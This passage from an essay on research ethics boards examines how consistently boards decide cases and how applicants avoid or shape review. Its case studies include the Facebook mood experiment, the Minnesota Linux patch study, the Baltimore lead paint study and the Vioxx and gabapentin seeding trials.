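Boards also rely on their own earlier decisions, which Stark calls local precedents. Once members have decided how to treat a certain kind of study, they can apply the same decision to the next one, which saves time and treats applicants alike. But boards have no common body of case law. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*, an article from a Thai faculty of tropical medicine, reports researchers' complaint that nobody compiles boards' rulings, so each new board invents many of its own rules.

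The Coastal committee set a precedent on purpose. Its members distrusted one organisation's research programme, so they limited the data it could collect and asked to review all its future proposals. "We knew what they were up to," one explained. When the researchers later tried to collect more data, the committee held them to the original conditions, which a committee new to the programme might not have known about.

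Over time the same arrangement made approval easier. Coastal's members still doubted the scientific value of the work, but they had gone over the arguments so often that these applications became some of the least debated on the agenda. A precedent can therefore hold an applicant to a promise, but it can also make a doubtful kind of study routine. If two boards decide their first hard case differently, each can stay consistent with its own decisions for years while disagreeing with the other.

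### How often boards approve, revise and refuse

Most boards seldom refuse a study outright, but ask for changes and then approve it. In England in 2023–24, 70 percent of the studies other than drug trials that went to a full meeting first received a provisional opinion. For drug trials, committees can give only a provisional opinion at that stage, because the final opinion is issued together with the drug regulator's decision. Of 608 such trials, 574 (94 percent) later received a favourable opinion and 27 (4 percent) an unfavourable one.

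New Zealand's figures look stricter. The Central Health and Disability Ethics Committee's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) covers one of the country's four national committees, which gave 96 applications a full review in the year to June 2024. It approved two as submitted, 29 subject to conditions, and another 42 after a provisional decision. Nine were still pending, and the committee declined 14, or 15 percent. Four of the 14 applicants had not consulted Māori communities sufficiently. The chair also complained that if an applicant's reply to a provisional decision leaves any issue unresolved, the rules allow the reviewer only to decline. The committee may therefore have declined some applications for which it would otherwise have requested further changes.

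The American evidence is older. The teaching-hospital board that was nearly always unanimous considered 168 new protocols in a year and refused none. It approved 28 percent without comment and 64 percent with comments, and deferred the other 13, nine of which it approved on resubmission. *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research*, by the American Association of University Professors, cites a study for the National Institutes of Health that found much the same pattern nationally. Boards rejected few proposals but approved fewer than 20 percent as submitted.

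A low refusal rate does not prove that boards are lax, because researchers write their protocols with the board in mind and may drop a plan they expect it to reject. A board that often asks for revisions is not necessarily careful, since a revision can be anything from a new safety check to a corrected comma. Boards that approve nearly everything will agree most of the time, however good or bad their judgement is, so studies of agreement should be read with approval rates in mind.

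### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two judges achieve. A kappa of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose that two boards review the same 100 protocols. Each approves 90, and they reach the same verdict on 84, which sounds respectable. But if each board had picked its 90 approvals by lottery, both would approve a given protocol with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both would refuse it with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance alone gives 82 percent agreement. The boards have beaten it by 2 percentage points out of a possible 18:

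kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

To produce these totals, both boards must approve the same 82 protocols and refuse the same two. The second board approves eight of the ten protocols that the first refuses. If the first board's refusals were all correct, an applicant with a bad study would have a good chance of approval at the second.

When refusals are rare, a few cases can change kappa a lot. If the boards had agreed on four refusals instead of two, it would have been 0.33. Kappa also measures only agreement, so two boards that overlook the same danger in every protocol can still score 1.

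In *Consistency in decision making by research ethics committees*, Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2006) applied this measure to decisions by real UK committees on 18 applications, each of which three committees had reviewed independently. All three reached the same decision on 11 of them, and kappa was about 0.29. With only 18 applications, that level of agreement could still be due to chance.

*Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (Plous and Herzog, 2001), a larger American study, found no statistical relationship between two committees' verdicts on the same animal research protocols. Each of 50 randomly sampled committees supplied three protocols it had recently reviewed, 150 in all, and another committee in the sample reviewed them again. The second committee approved most of the protocols that the first had turned down.

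These committees approve an average of 98 percent of their own institution's proposals, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The second committees did not know the applicants as the first ones did, which may explain some of the difference. But local knowledge does not easily explain why reviewers found 61 percent of the protocols difficult to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing in their reasons for using those animals in those numbers.

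### One protocol, many boards

Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz tested whether boards would notice planted faults. In *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards* (1982), which the National Academies summarise, they sent three protocols to 32 boards at major universities with medical colleges, and 22 took part. Every protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. A substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. Most objected to the consent forms, but they did not consistently identify the same deficiencies.

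The chair of one participating board replied that judging scientific design was not part of a board's job. That defence is as weak here as it was for the Swiss licensing authorities, because boards too must weigh a study's risks against the knowledge it is expected to yield.

Shah, Whittle and colleagues, in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), looked at a narrower judgement. They telephoned the chairs of 188 US boards and asked how risky certain procedures were for healthy 11-year-olds. The answer has legal consequences. If a study offers a child no prospect of direct benefit, a board may approve it only when the risk is minimal or a "minor increase" over minimal. The chairs answered as follows, with the remainder undecided:

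| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Electromyography (recording electrical activity in muscles) | 9% | 44% | 41% |
| One antibiotic dose with a 1 in 100,000 chance of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

A quarter of the chairs would thus treat an allergy test as too dangerous to approve without a direct benefit, and another quarter put it in the lowest category of risk. The chairs answered individually by telephone, and discussion with a full board might have changed some of their answers. But four in five had at least six years' experience on a board.

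In England, the HRA has compared whole committees by having them review the same real application as an exercise. Trace and Kolstoe analysed the minutes from two rounds. In one, 15 committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavourable one, so two committees picked at random would have agreed just under half the time. In the other, 20 committees considered the sleeping boxes and split 15 to five.

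The committees differed even more in what they noticed. Those reviewing the herbal medicine trial raised 130 separate issues, only eight of which came up in more than half the committees. Five of the 15 recorded no comment on whether infections might get worse or how the researchers would detect side effects. Trace and Kolstoe also found that, on average, 23 percent of the issues a committee raised about the herbal medicine trial were ones that most committees had raised, compared with 35 percent for the sleeping boxes.

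Both rounds had weaknesses as tests. Members knew they were taking part in an exercise, which seems to have made some committees unusually thorough and others oddly brief. They also could not question the researchers, as they would have in a real review, and a conversation might have turned some refusals into approvals. The minutes varied in quality.

A third test avoided most of these problems. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and colleagues submitted one real trial to 12 English committees through the normal system, with the HRA's help and without telling the members. The trial compared two common ways of managing premature babies' feeding around blood transfusions, and would enrol babies unless their parents opted out. The researchers attended meetings or were available by telephone, and replied to the committees'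 letters in a standard way. One committee approved the trial at once, one refused it at once and ten asked for a response. Eight of those ten then approved it and two refused, so nine committees approved the trial in total and three refused it.

That is better than the exercises suggest, and all three refusals were for the same clear reason, that opt-out consent was ethically invalid. Yet on average, only 32 percent of the issues a committee raised were also raised by most of the others. This can be a nuisance for researchers working at several sites. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, a review of the American evidence, found that boards given identical protocols sometimes asked for competing revisions.

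### When disagreement is reasonable

Defenders of boards reply that some disagreement should be expected, and is even healthy. The approval criteria call for judgement, and moral standards change. Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues (1993), in *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards*, asked whether anyone should expect consistent standards in a field as unsettled as AIDS research then was. Local conditions also differ, and a committee may know that many patients in its area need a leaflet in another language, or that a clinic lacks resuscitation equipment.

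The dispute over opt-out consent fits this defence well. All 12 committees discussed the issue but disagreed about it, as ethicists have. More training would not settle the question, and perhaps should not. Values can also influence verdicts where the rules leave little room for them. Ceci and colleagues found that a study's politically sensitive aims affected its chances of approval.

Much of the recorded disagreement arose because boards overlooked omissions or interpreted rules differently. Whether a consent form includes a required item is a matter of fact, so boards that found different gaps in Goldman and Katz's forms had overlooked some of them. Ten percent of the chairs in Shah's survey counted payment as a direct benefit to a child, contrary to the official guidebook for boards. English committees disagreed over what "storage" of human tissue meant under the same national law.

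The antibiotic question is especially informative because Shah and colleagues told the chairs the risk of death, so they did not have to estimate it. The risk was about the same as a child's on one car trip across town in rush hour. The federal definition of minimal risk compares the size of a risk with the risks of daily life, whatever the reason for taking them. A chair might object that parents drive their children around for the children's own good, which is a serious moral point but does not affect the comparison. Under that definition, the 59 percent who put the dose in the highest category were probably misjudging how dangerous ordinary life is.

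Differences in values also cannot easily explain why committees raised such different issues, because two committees with opposing views on placebos should both bring up the placebo and then disagree about it. In the herbal medicine exercise, most issues came up in only a few committees, which looks more like uneven attention. Many of the issues were trivial, so a committee could skip them without harm, but missing a safety problem is more serious. A second board could help by catching such a problem, although in a dispute about values it would only add another veto.

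The HRA has since changed its exercise because reviewing the circulated applications took up meeting time, and analysing the minutes took so long that committees received the results late. In late 2023 it instead tried an online survey of individual members about payments to young people who take part in research, and 207 members answered. The new format is faster and aims to build consensus on such questions, but it no longer shows whether two committees would give the same verdict on the same study. The HRA's regular statistics, in *Research Ethics Committee review* (updated in July 2026), do not show this either. They give the number of final opinions in the UK (3,990 in 2025) and the median time they took, about four weeks.

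## Describing a project so that it needs little review or none

Before a board judges a study, somebody has to decide whether the board needs to see it. Some filter is sensible, because a board that debated every classroom quiz and customer survey would have little time left for drug trials. But the person filtering usually works from the applicant's own description. If the project does not count as research on people, the applicant never has to show a board that the risks are reasonable or that the subjects have consented.

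### How US rules sort projects

Five questions, asked roughly in this order, determine how much review a project needs under the Common Rule. The definitions in the first three come from *Engagement of Institutions in Human Subjects Research* (2008), by the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees boards.

1. Is the project research? It is if it is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A shop that tries out two prices only to decide what to charge is not doing research in this sense.
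2. Does it involve human subjects? A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information, or obtains data by intervening or interacting with that person. Changing someone's surroundings for the sake of the research is an intervention, and communicating with someone is an interaction.
3. Does the federal government conduct or support the study, and is the institution "engaged" in it? An institution is generally engaged if its staff obtain data by intervening or interacting with subjects, obtain identifiable private information about them, or obtain their consent.
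4. Does the study fit an exempt category? The first category in the U.S. Army Medical Research and Development Command's *Exemptions 45 CFR 46.104* is research on "normal educational practices" that are unlikely to harm students' learning.
5. If the study is not exempt, can it have expedited review instead of going to the full board? Besides posing only minimal risk, it must use procedures on an official list.

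Some of these answers depend on a forecast, such as whether a new way of teaching fractions is likely to set pupils back. Others depend on the applicant's purpose, so two teams could do the same thing to the same people, and only the team that hoped to publish a general finding would need a board's review.

### Who does the sorting

US regulations do not specify who may decide that a study is exempt, so an institution can let researchers decide for themselves. HHS has long recommended against this, because researchers have a conflict of interest and often do not know the regulations in detail. It warns that without extra protections, such a policy "would likely risk inaccurate determinations". HHS gives no error rate, so the warning rests on the incentives. A researcher who answers "exempt" can start sooner, and a mistake may never come to light if nobody else looks at the project.

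At many universities, someone other than the researcher decides how much review a project needs. Under the University of Nevada, Reno's *Exempt Review and Approval*, a reviewer can ask the researcher for more information before deciding, and the researcher usually gets an answer within two to ten business days. For expedited review, the next level up, Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 8-2* lets a reviewer send a study to the full board even if it is on the list for expedited review.

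HHS also describes a faster arrangement, in which the researcher completes and files a checklist or web form of simple yes-or-no questions and begins work at once if the answers clearly indicate an exemption. HHS accepts this procedure only if it leads to correct determinations.

A staff reviewer has less to gain from a lenient answer than the researcher does, but still depends on what the researcher writes. GAO's investigators exploited this when they persuaded Coast to skip its risk assessment by falsely claiming FDA clearance. A checklist can help if it asks about plain facts. A researcher can talk themselves into answering "no" to "Is this human subjects research?" much more easily than to "Will you contact people who do not know they are in a study?" A false answer to the second question is also easier to prove later. HHS advises institutions to record which exempt category they applied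 so that auditors can check it.

### The Facebook experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw in their News Feed, the page that shows posts from their friends. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list. Facebook withheld some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. It also withheld a similar share of posts, chosen at random, from control groups.

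The company wanted to test the common worry that friends' good news makes people feel worse about their own lives. The results suggested the opposite, but the effect was tiny. Users who saw fewer positive posts used roughly one fewer positive word per thousand.

Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in June 2014 with Jeffrey Hancock, a communication professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory, who had been Hancock's graduate student. PNAS required its authors to have approval from their institution's board, but Cornell's board had decided that it did not need to review the project.

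The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) presents Cornell's explanation alongside the other accounts. Cornell said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only results, never users' data, so he was "not directly engaged in human research". Robinson Meyer (2014), in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment*, reported that Facebook had run the experiment before anyone consulted Cornell's review board. By then, the board could not have protected the subjects, whatever it decided.

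Cornell's decision was a defensible reading of the federal guidance. OHRP's list of activities that make an institution engaged in research does not include designing a study, and Facebook's staff altered the feeds. Cornell said its researchers' part was limited to "initial discussions", analysing the results and helping to write the paper. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's note on contributions, which lists all three authors as having "designed research". Michigan State University counts a key role in designing a study as engagement, so under its policy that note would have been a reason for review.

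OHRP wrote its engagement guidance for research with HHS support, in which at least one institution must be engaged. If one university is not engaged, another institution still has to obtain a board's approval. That was not true here, because Facebook was a private company with no duty to follow the Common Rule. Once Cornell was judged not to be engaged, no board had to approve the study. Federal funding might have changed this. Cornell's press release originally named the Army Research Office as a funder, but the university later corrected it to say that the study had no external funding.

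James Grimmelmann, a law professor at the University of Maryland, calls such an arrangement "IRB laundering". In *The Laboratorium* (2015), he defines it as a regulated institution outsourcing enough work to an unregulated one to evade review and informed consent. According to Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board*, the complaints that followed went to the Federal Trade Commission, the federal research ethics office and Maryland's attorney general.

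There is little evidence of the intent that "laundering" suggests. Facebook approached Hancock because of his earlier work on whether emotions spread through text, and it could lawfully have run the experiment without him. PressThink's *Why do they give us tenure?* (2014), by a critic who heard Hancock speak, reports his defence that he had thought the risk minimal because Facebook's algorithm alters feeds all the time, and far more drastically than the experiment did.

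That may well be right about the size of the risk, and US boards can waive consent for some minimal-risk studies. But it is an argument for a board to consider, and no board did. Using Facebook's usual conduct as the benchmark also means that the more a company manipulates its users, the more harmless another manipulation will seem.

The authors' weaker claim was that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy. Robinson Meyer cites a *Forbes* report that the policy in force during the experiment did not mention research. Facebook added the word in May 2012, four months after the experiment.

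The paper's editor at PNAS also mistook Cornell's decision not to review the study for an approval. Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper, said the authors' revision letter claimed Cornell's approval for a "pre-existing dataset". The dataset was pre-existing only because Facebook had run the experiment before Cornell's board considered it. Verma, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, quotes a more accurate statement from the authors, that Cornell had found the project to be outside its review programme. Fiske may have misread the letter, or the authors may have described the decision loosely. Either way, Fiske, who had chaired a review board for ten years, judged that PNAS should not second-guess Cornell's decision.

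Inder Verma, the editor-in-chief of PNAS, published the expression of concern in July 2014. He wrote that Facebook may have collected the data in ways "not fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper. TIME reported that Kramer apologised for the way the authors had described the research and for any anxiety it had caused, but maintained that the question had been worth investigating. Hancock said he would not do the study again, because people had made clear that they did not want their emotions manipulated.

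According to Michelle Meyer's *Facebook Announces New Research Policies* (2014), Facebook changed its research practices that October in response to the outcry. But not all of its incentives favoured openness. A commentary from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center observed that experiments that only serve Facebook's business attract less scrutiny than experiments that answer a general question in a journal. Yet the commentary argued that the business experiments probably pose more risk to users and benefit society less. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, a section of a textbook on social research, raises the possibility that the criticism drove such experiments out of public view.

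### The Linux kernel study

The Linux kernel is the core of a widely used free operating system. Outsiders can propose a change, called a patch, by e-mail, and developers called maintainers decide whether to accept it. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether an attacker could add a security flaw to the kernel by hiding it in a patch that looked useful. They called such patches "hypocrite commits".

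In August 2020 the researchers tried this on real maintainers. They sent five patches, including an ordinary bug fix, from two accounts under false identities, according to the description quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) attributes four patches to the study. One of the four was valid, and none got past review.

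The researchers did not ask their university's board before sending the patches. In a Q&A reported in TechRadar's *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel*, they explained that they had not considered the project "human research". The board looked at it only afterwards, and agreed with them. By then it was too late to require the obvious safeguard of getting permission from a few senior maintainers in advance. Similarly, when companies send staff fake phishing e-mails, a manager authorises the test without the recipients knowing.

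Under the federal definition, writing to the maintainers was clearly an interaction. It is less clear whether the researchers obtained data *about* the maintainers. In their apology, reproduced in AskWoody's *Linux banned University of Minnesota for sending buggy patches*, the researchers said their goal was "to identify issues with the patching process". On that view, a maintainer's reply is information about a procedure, much as a shop assistant's answer about opening hours is information about the shop.

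The comparison fails because patch review is largely people reading code, and the experiment tested whether those people would notice a flaw. Mike Dolan of the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports the kernel's development, made the same point in a letter to the university: "The Linux kernel developers are not test subjects".

Readers argued over the definition in the comments on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), published by the Linux news site LWN. One objected that, under such a broad definition, anyone who sent in an ordinary patch and later wrote about it in a paper would have experimented on humans. One of four researchers who had complained about the study replied that wasting people's time without their consent is also a harm, and that a research group cannot decide for itself whether its experiment on people is ethical.

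The objection has some merit, because the federal definition of a human subject mentions neither deception nor harm. But this study used false names and deliberately flawed code, so a reviewer could easily have told it apart from routine work.

The researchers probably misread the rules honestly. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research (2025)* describes them as lacking an "upfront understanding that they were conducting human subjects research". Lu also discussed the paper on Twitter in November 2020, which would have been odd for someone who knew they had dodged a review. Their reading was still convenient for them, since a board might have delayed the experiment or insisted on changes. It was also convenient for the university. A commenter on LWN pointed out that the National Science Foundation had funded the work, so admitting that it was research on people could have led to penalties.

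The study impressed other computer scientists at first. *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper* (Corbet, 2021) reports that four reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, put the paper in the top 5 percent of submissions. The organisers received the complaint around the start of December 2020, but in April 2021 the paper was still due to appear.

That month, researchers from the same university sent the maintainers another batch of poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected a second experiment and banned contributions from the whole university. The university says these patches came from a separate project and were sent in good faith. On 21 April the computer science department suspended the research and promised to investigate how it had been approved, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel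 research* (2021).

The researchers apologised three days later for not finding a way to get the community's permission, and had withdrawn the paper by 6 May, when IEEE S&P (2021) published a statement. Eighty-five developers helped recheck the university's earlier contributions, which was far more work than the original patches had caused.

The conference's reviewers were the last people who could question the study before publication, and IEEE S&P announced its own ethics review board for 2022. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) counts the case among the controversies that increased interest in ethical practice in security research.

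### Avoiding the gate

No board judged either experiment before it took place, so it made no difference how strict the criteria were or how carefully members would have applied them. An applicant can avoid needing approval by influencing the rule that decides which projects need it. At Cornell, the timing and the division of labour put the experiment outside the board's remit. At Minnesota, the researchers saw their subject as a process and omitted the people who carried it out.

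Neither outcome required bad faith. A researcher who sincerely adopts the most convenient reading of an unclear rule avoids review just as a cynical one does, and a board that never sees the project cannot tell them apart. These mistakes are also harder to find than bad approvals, because an approved study leaves a protocol and meeting minutes, while a project that its researchers classed as outside the rules may leave no record.

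People outside the board can then mistake the classification for a moral verdict, as Fiske did. In *No Humans Here*, Pater, Fiesler and Zimmer note that researchers often rely on boards' determinations to settle ethical questions, even when their work falls outside the usual definition of research on people. But a board that finds a project outside its remit has not judged it acceptable, and may not have considered its risks at all.

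Sending every doubtful project to the full board would close this gap but add a considerable burden. Projects can already be given too much review. A Michigan project on hospital safety checklists, for example, stopped after federal officials decided it should not have been exempt. A less burdensome remedy would be to sort projects by what will happen to people. An institution could require a second person to look at any project in which its researchers help to deceive people or secretly alter what they see, whatever the purpose and whoever carries out the work. Both experiments would have needed this second look. An applicant could still lie about the facts, but could no longer escape review just by choosing a convenient label.

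## Wording the purpose, benefits and risks of a study to win approval

An applicant who accepts that a project needs review still decides how to describe it. In 1985 the psychologists Stephen Ceci, Douglas Peters and Jonathan Plotkin published an experiment in *American Psychologist* on how much a study's stated aim affects a board's verdict. They sent hypothetical proposals for research on hiring to 157 university boards. In some versions the aim was to find out whether employers discriminated against women and minorities, or against white men. In others the aim was politically milder, to find out whether employers discriminated by height and weight. The researchers also planted ethical problems, such as deception, in some proposals of each kind. This let them compare verdicts on proposals that had different aims but treated their subjects identically.

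Boards were about twice as likely to refuse the politically sensitive proposals. They approved about 95 percent of the neutral proposals with no planted ethical problem, but only around half of the equivalent sensitive ones. An ethical problem made refusal more likely for neutral proposals, as it should, but made little difference for sensitive ones. The main reason boards gave for refusing sensitive proposals was the findings' possible political impact, although the federal criteria tell boards not to consider a study's possible long-range effects on public policy.

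The experiment shows that boards react strongly to a study's stated aim, although the aim has no bearing on what happens to the subjects. It does not quite show that rewording a study changes the verdict, because the aim is a real part of a study and these aims differed. But a researcher who knows how boards react could describe a study of racial discrimination as research on "how employers weigh applicants' characteristics", and nobody reading the protocol could call that untrue.

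### Four ways to describe one risk

Strategic framing means choosing how to describe a plan in order to influence the verdict. It ranges from harmless to fraudulent. Suppose that in an earlier trial of a drug, three of the 40 people who took it had abnormal liver test results and recovered once they stopped taking it. An applicant who wants to test the drug again could write any of the following.

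| Grade | What the applicant writes | What a careful reader of the file could discover |
|---|---|---|
| Clear writing | Three of 40 people had abnormal liver tests. All three recovered after stopping the drug. | The risk, at once |
| Selective emphasis | The drug was well tolerated, and 37 of 40 people had normal liver tests throughout. | The risk, by subtraction |
| Omission | The drug was well tolerated. | Nothing, unless another document mentions the liver tests or the reader knows that similar drugs harm the liver |
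| Falsehood | All 40 people had normal liver tests. | Nothing, unless another document contradicts it |

Boards should welcome clear writing, even when an applicant's only motive is to get approved. But clear writing is poor evidence of good character, and it became weaker evidence once AI could write applications. When an applicant plays down some facts and emphasizes others, all of them are still in the application, so a board can find them by reading slowly, though this is hard with five applications on the agenda.

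An omission is in one way harder to catch than a lie, because board members first have to think to ask about the missing fact. A false statement gives a suspicious reader something to check. Coast, for example, could have checked the claim that the FDA had cleared Adhesiabloc. Omission is also safer for the applicant, who can say later that the missing fact did not seem relevant. The sponsors who told German boards so little about their animal experiments could have said this.

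A study's purpose is harder to check than its risks. Earlier trials produce laboratory results that someone outside the company may have seen, but evidence of why the company wants to run a trial is usually in its own e-mails.

### The lead paint study in Baltimore

In one well-known case, the review board itself proposed the more convenient description of a study. The Kennedy Krieger Institute, which is associated with Johns Hopkins University, wanted to find cheaper ways to protect children from lead paint in Baltimore's old houses. Lead dust harms young children's mental development. Removing the hazard completely could cost more than a house was worth, and some landlords had abandoned their properties.

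The researchers planned to compare five groups of 25 houses. Three groups would receive partial repairs, with the cost capped at $1,650, $3,500 or about $7,000 per house. One comparison group would be old houses that had already had full lead removal, and the other would be modern houses that had presumably never contained lead paint. For two years the researchers would measure the lead in the dust of each house and in the blood of the young children who lived there.

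The Johns Hopkins board was uneasy about drawing blood from the children in modern houses, because federal rules restrict research on children who stand to gain nothing from it. On 11 May 1992 the board wrote to Mark Farfel, who led the research, and pointed out that calling these children "normal" controls amounted to admitting that they would not benefit. The board thought it "much more acceptable" to say that the researchers were studying them to find out how much lead children pick up outside the home. The children would then benefit by learning whether safe housing alone kept their lead levels acceptable. The board suggested that Farfel change the consent forms to match.

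The researchers would take the same blood samples from the children at the same intervals under either description. Two families later sued the institute, and Maryland's highest court quoted the letter in *Ericka Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc* (Cathell, 2001). The court said the board had suggested a way to "miscast the characteristics of the study" to avoid the responsibilities that come with non-therapeutic research on children. The court also considered an in-house board not objective enough to be the final judge of such research.

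The board's wording was selective, though not exactly false. Families in modern houses would have learned something about exposure outside the home, and some might have been glad to, but the board presented this by-product of the study as a reason for doing it. The wording may also have been unnecessary. Most of the chairs in Shah's survey rated a single blood draw as minimal risk, and a study with minimal risk does not have to benefit the child. The plan here was for five draws over two years, so the rating was less certain, but the board could have argued openly that the risk was minimal.

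The letter also had little to do with what happened to the two children in the lawsuit, since neither seems to have lived in a modern house. Myron Higgins's family had moved into a partly repaired house, and Ericka Grimes apparently lived in a house that was supposed to be free of lead already. Their complaint concerned what the researchers had not told their mothers.

The consent form that Ericka's mother signed said that the repairs were "not intended, or expected, to completely remove exposure to lead". But Cathell found no clear statement in it that lead might build up in Ericka's blood, or that the researchers needed her to stay in the house while they measured the buildup. In March 1993 the researchers collected dust that turned out to contain "hot spots" of lead, but they didn't tell the mother until December. By September, the lead in Ericka's blood had risen from under 9 micrograms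 per decilitre, then considered normal, to 32, considered highly elevated.

The institute's lawyer told the court that the families had benefited because the institute had improved houses that were in disrepair. David Buchanan and Franklin Miller made a broader defence in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2006. They argued that research on a cheaper and less effective remedy can be ethical, under strict conditions, if the remedy could reach people who would otherwise go without. This is a serious argument, because few poor families in Baltimore could expect a landlord to pay for full lead removal, and a rule against studying anything less would not have changed that. But it defends the study rather than the way the researchers described it. If the case for partial repairs was that good, the researchers could have explained it plainly to the parents.

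The court used extreme language in places, comparing the study with Tuskegee and with Nazi typhus experiments. It also appeared to forbid parents from enrolling a child in non-therapeutic research that carried any risk. Researchers protested that this would end much harmless work with children. In October 2001 the court refused to reconsider the case but clarified that "any risk" meant risk beyond the minimal kind found in any endeavour. It added that its only legal conclusion was that the lower court should not have dismissed the families' claims without a trial. Its harsh account of the board therefore rests on a thin pre-trial record, not on findings made after both sides had presented evidence. The letter is damaging even without that account, because anyone can read what the board proposed.

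The case also differs from the usual one, in which an applicant tries to steer a plan around a board's objections. The board members knew the rules better than the researchers did and probably wanted a useful study to go ahead. A board in that position can tell the applicant which wording will meet the criteria, and then judge that the application meets them.

### Two trials with a hidden marketing purpose

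A seeding trial is a clinical trial that a drug company runs mainly to get doctors into the habit of prescribing its product. The company recruits hundreds of ordinary doctors, gives them the title of investigator, and pays them for each patient they enrol. In *Seeding Trials*, Sox and Rennie (2008) point out that a company that wanted good data would do better to use a few large medical centres.

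Many people suspected that such trials existed, but proof came only through lawsuits. Patients sued Merck over heart problems they blamed on its painkiller Vioxx, and the company had to hand over about a million documents. Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008) used these documents in *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial* to reconstruct a trial that began in 1999, as Merck was launching the drug. ADVANTAGE enrolled more than 5,500 people with osteoarthritis at 600 sites. Its stated purpose was to test whether Vioxx was gentler on the stomach and gut than naproxen, an older painkiller.

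Inside Merck, some employees described the trial differently. *Bad seed?* (2008), a report for members and staff of boards, quotes a form nominating marketing staff for recognition. According to the form, one objective of the trial was to let "a key physician group" try the product, to "accelerate uptake of Vioxx". Another employee wrote that the trial might be a seeding study, "but let's not call it that in our internal documents". According to Hill, Merck did not tell the boards, the participating doctors or the patients about the marketing aims, so the boards had only the scientific question to judge.

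Merck denied that ADVANTAGE was a seeding trial. Jonathan Edelman, of its research laboratories, said that doctors still doubted whether Vioxx was easier on the gut, and that no earlier trial had tested this in ordinary primary care. He said that Merck's medical department, not its marketers, had designed the trial, and that the company's heads of clinical research and biostatistics had approved it. He also said that the nomination form merely praised staff for making good use of the research, and that the employee who wrote "seeding study" did not understand the term.

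Edelman's defence has some merit. Hill and his co-authors had worked as paid consultants for the people suing Merck, and Hill called the science sound. The *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which Sox edited, had published the results in 2003 because its editors thought doctors would find them useful. But Merck was already running a better trial comparing the same two drugs, so ADVANTAGE could add less than its protocol implied. Whatever the proper name for it, the boards did not hear about a purpose that Merck's own staff considered worth a prize nomination.

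The second trial is harder to defend. In the mid-1990s Parke-Davis, now part of Pfizer, ran a trial called STEPS on its epilepsy drug gabapentin, sold as Neurontin. MDedge's *Details of 'Unethical' Gabapentin Trial Revealed* summarises findings from the company's files, published in 2011 by Samuel Krumholz, David Egilman and Joseph Ross, all consultants in litigation against the company. Parke-Davis recruited 772 doctors, many with little or no experience of trials, and 2,759 patients, fewer than four per doctor. The trial had no comparison group, and both doctors and patients knew what the patients were taking. The consent forms described a study to assess the drug's safety and tolerability and did not mention marketing, according to Psychiatric News' *When Drug Marketing Masqueraded as Scientific Study*.

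Parke-Davis also left out some of what it was going to do. Its sales representatives recorded data on individual patients and sat in on appointments, where they promoted gabapentin and discouraged the use of competing drugs. The marketing department tracked what each investigator prescribed, without telling them, and found that their prescriptions for gabapentin rose by 38 percent after they attended an introductory briefing. It also compared the investigators with a control group of neurologists outside the study, and found an increase only among the investigators.

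So the doctors were the subjects of a second, better-designed experiment, which had the control group that the patients' trial lacked. No board reviewed it as an experiment on doctors. If a board had been asked to, the company might have argued that a sales analysis for its own use was not research under the federal definition. When asked about the 2011 findings, a Pfizer spokesman said that gabapentin was an important and widely studied medicine.

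### What the design gave away

One board refused STEPS twice without knowing about the marketing. Its members objected that the entry criteria and outcome measures were "too vague to allow any scientific conclusions". They could reject the trial for its design without having to guess at anyone's motives.

Sox and Rennie suggest that boards look for several such clues:

- the trial has no control group, or everyone knows who is getting which drug;
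- the planned enrolment is very large for the importance of the question;
- the trial is short although the disease is chronic;
- regulators have already approved the drug.

None of these signs proves much alone, since plenty of honest trials have one or two of them, but together they should prompt questions. *Clinical drug trials in general practice*, an analysis of protocols from Norway, applies similar reasoning to a trial of the stomach drug esomeprazole. The company recruited about 400 family doctors, each of whom enrolled only a handful of patients, and chose an unusually large sample. The analysis finds that this looks like a seeding trial, but cannot confirm it without the company's internal documents.

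A well-designed trial shows fewer signs of its real purpose. Merck's ADVANTAGE trial was randomised, had a proper comparison drug and addressed a respectable question. The strongest sign against it was that other trials had answered the question or soon would, which a board could have learned only by looking into Merck's wider research programme.

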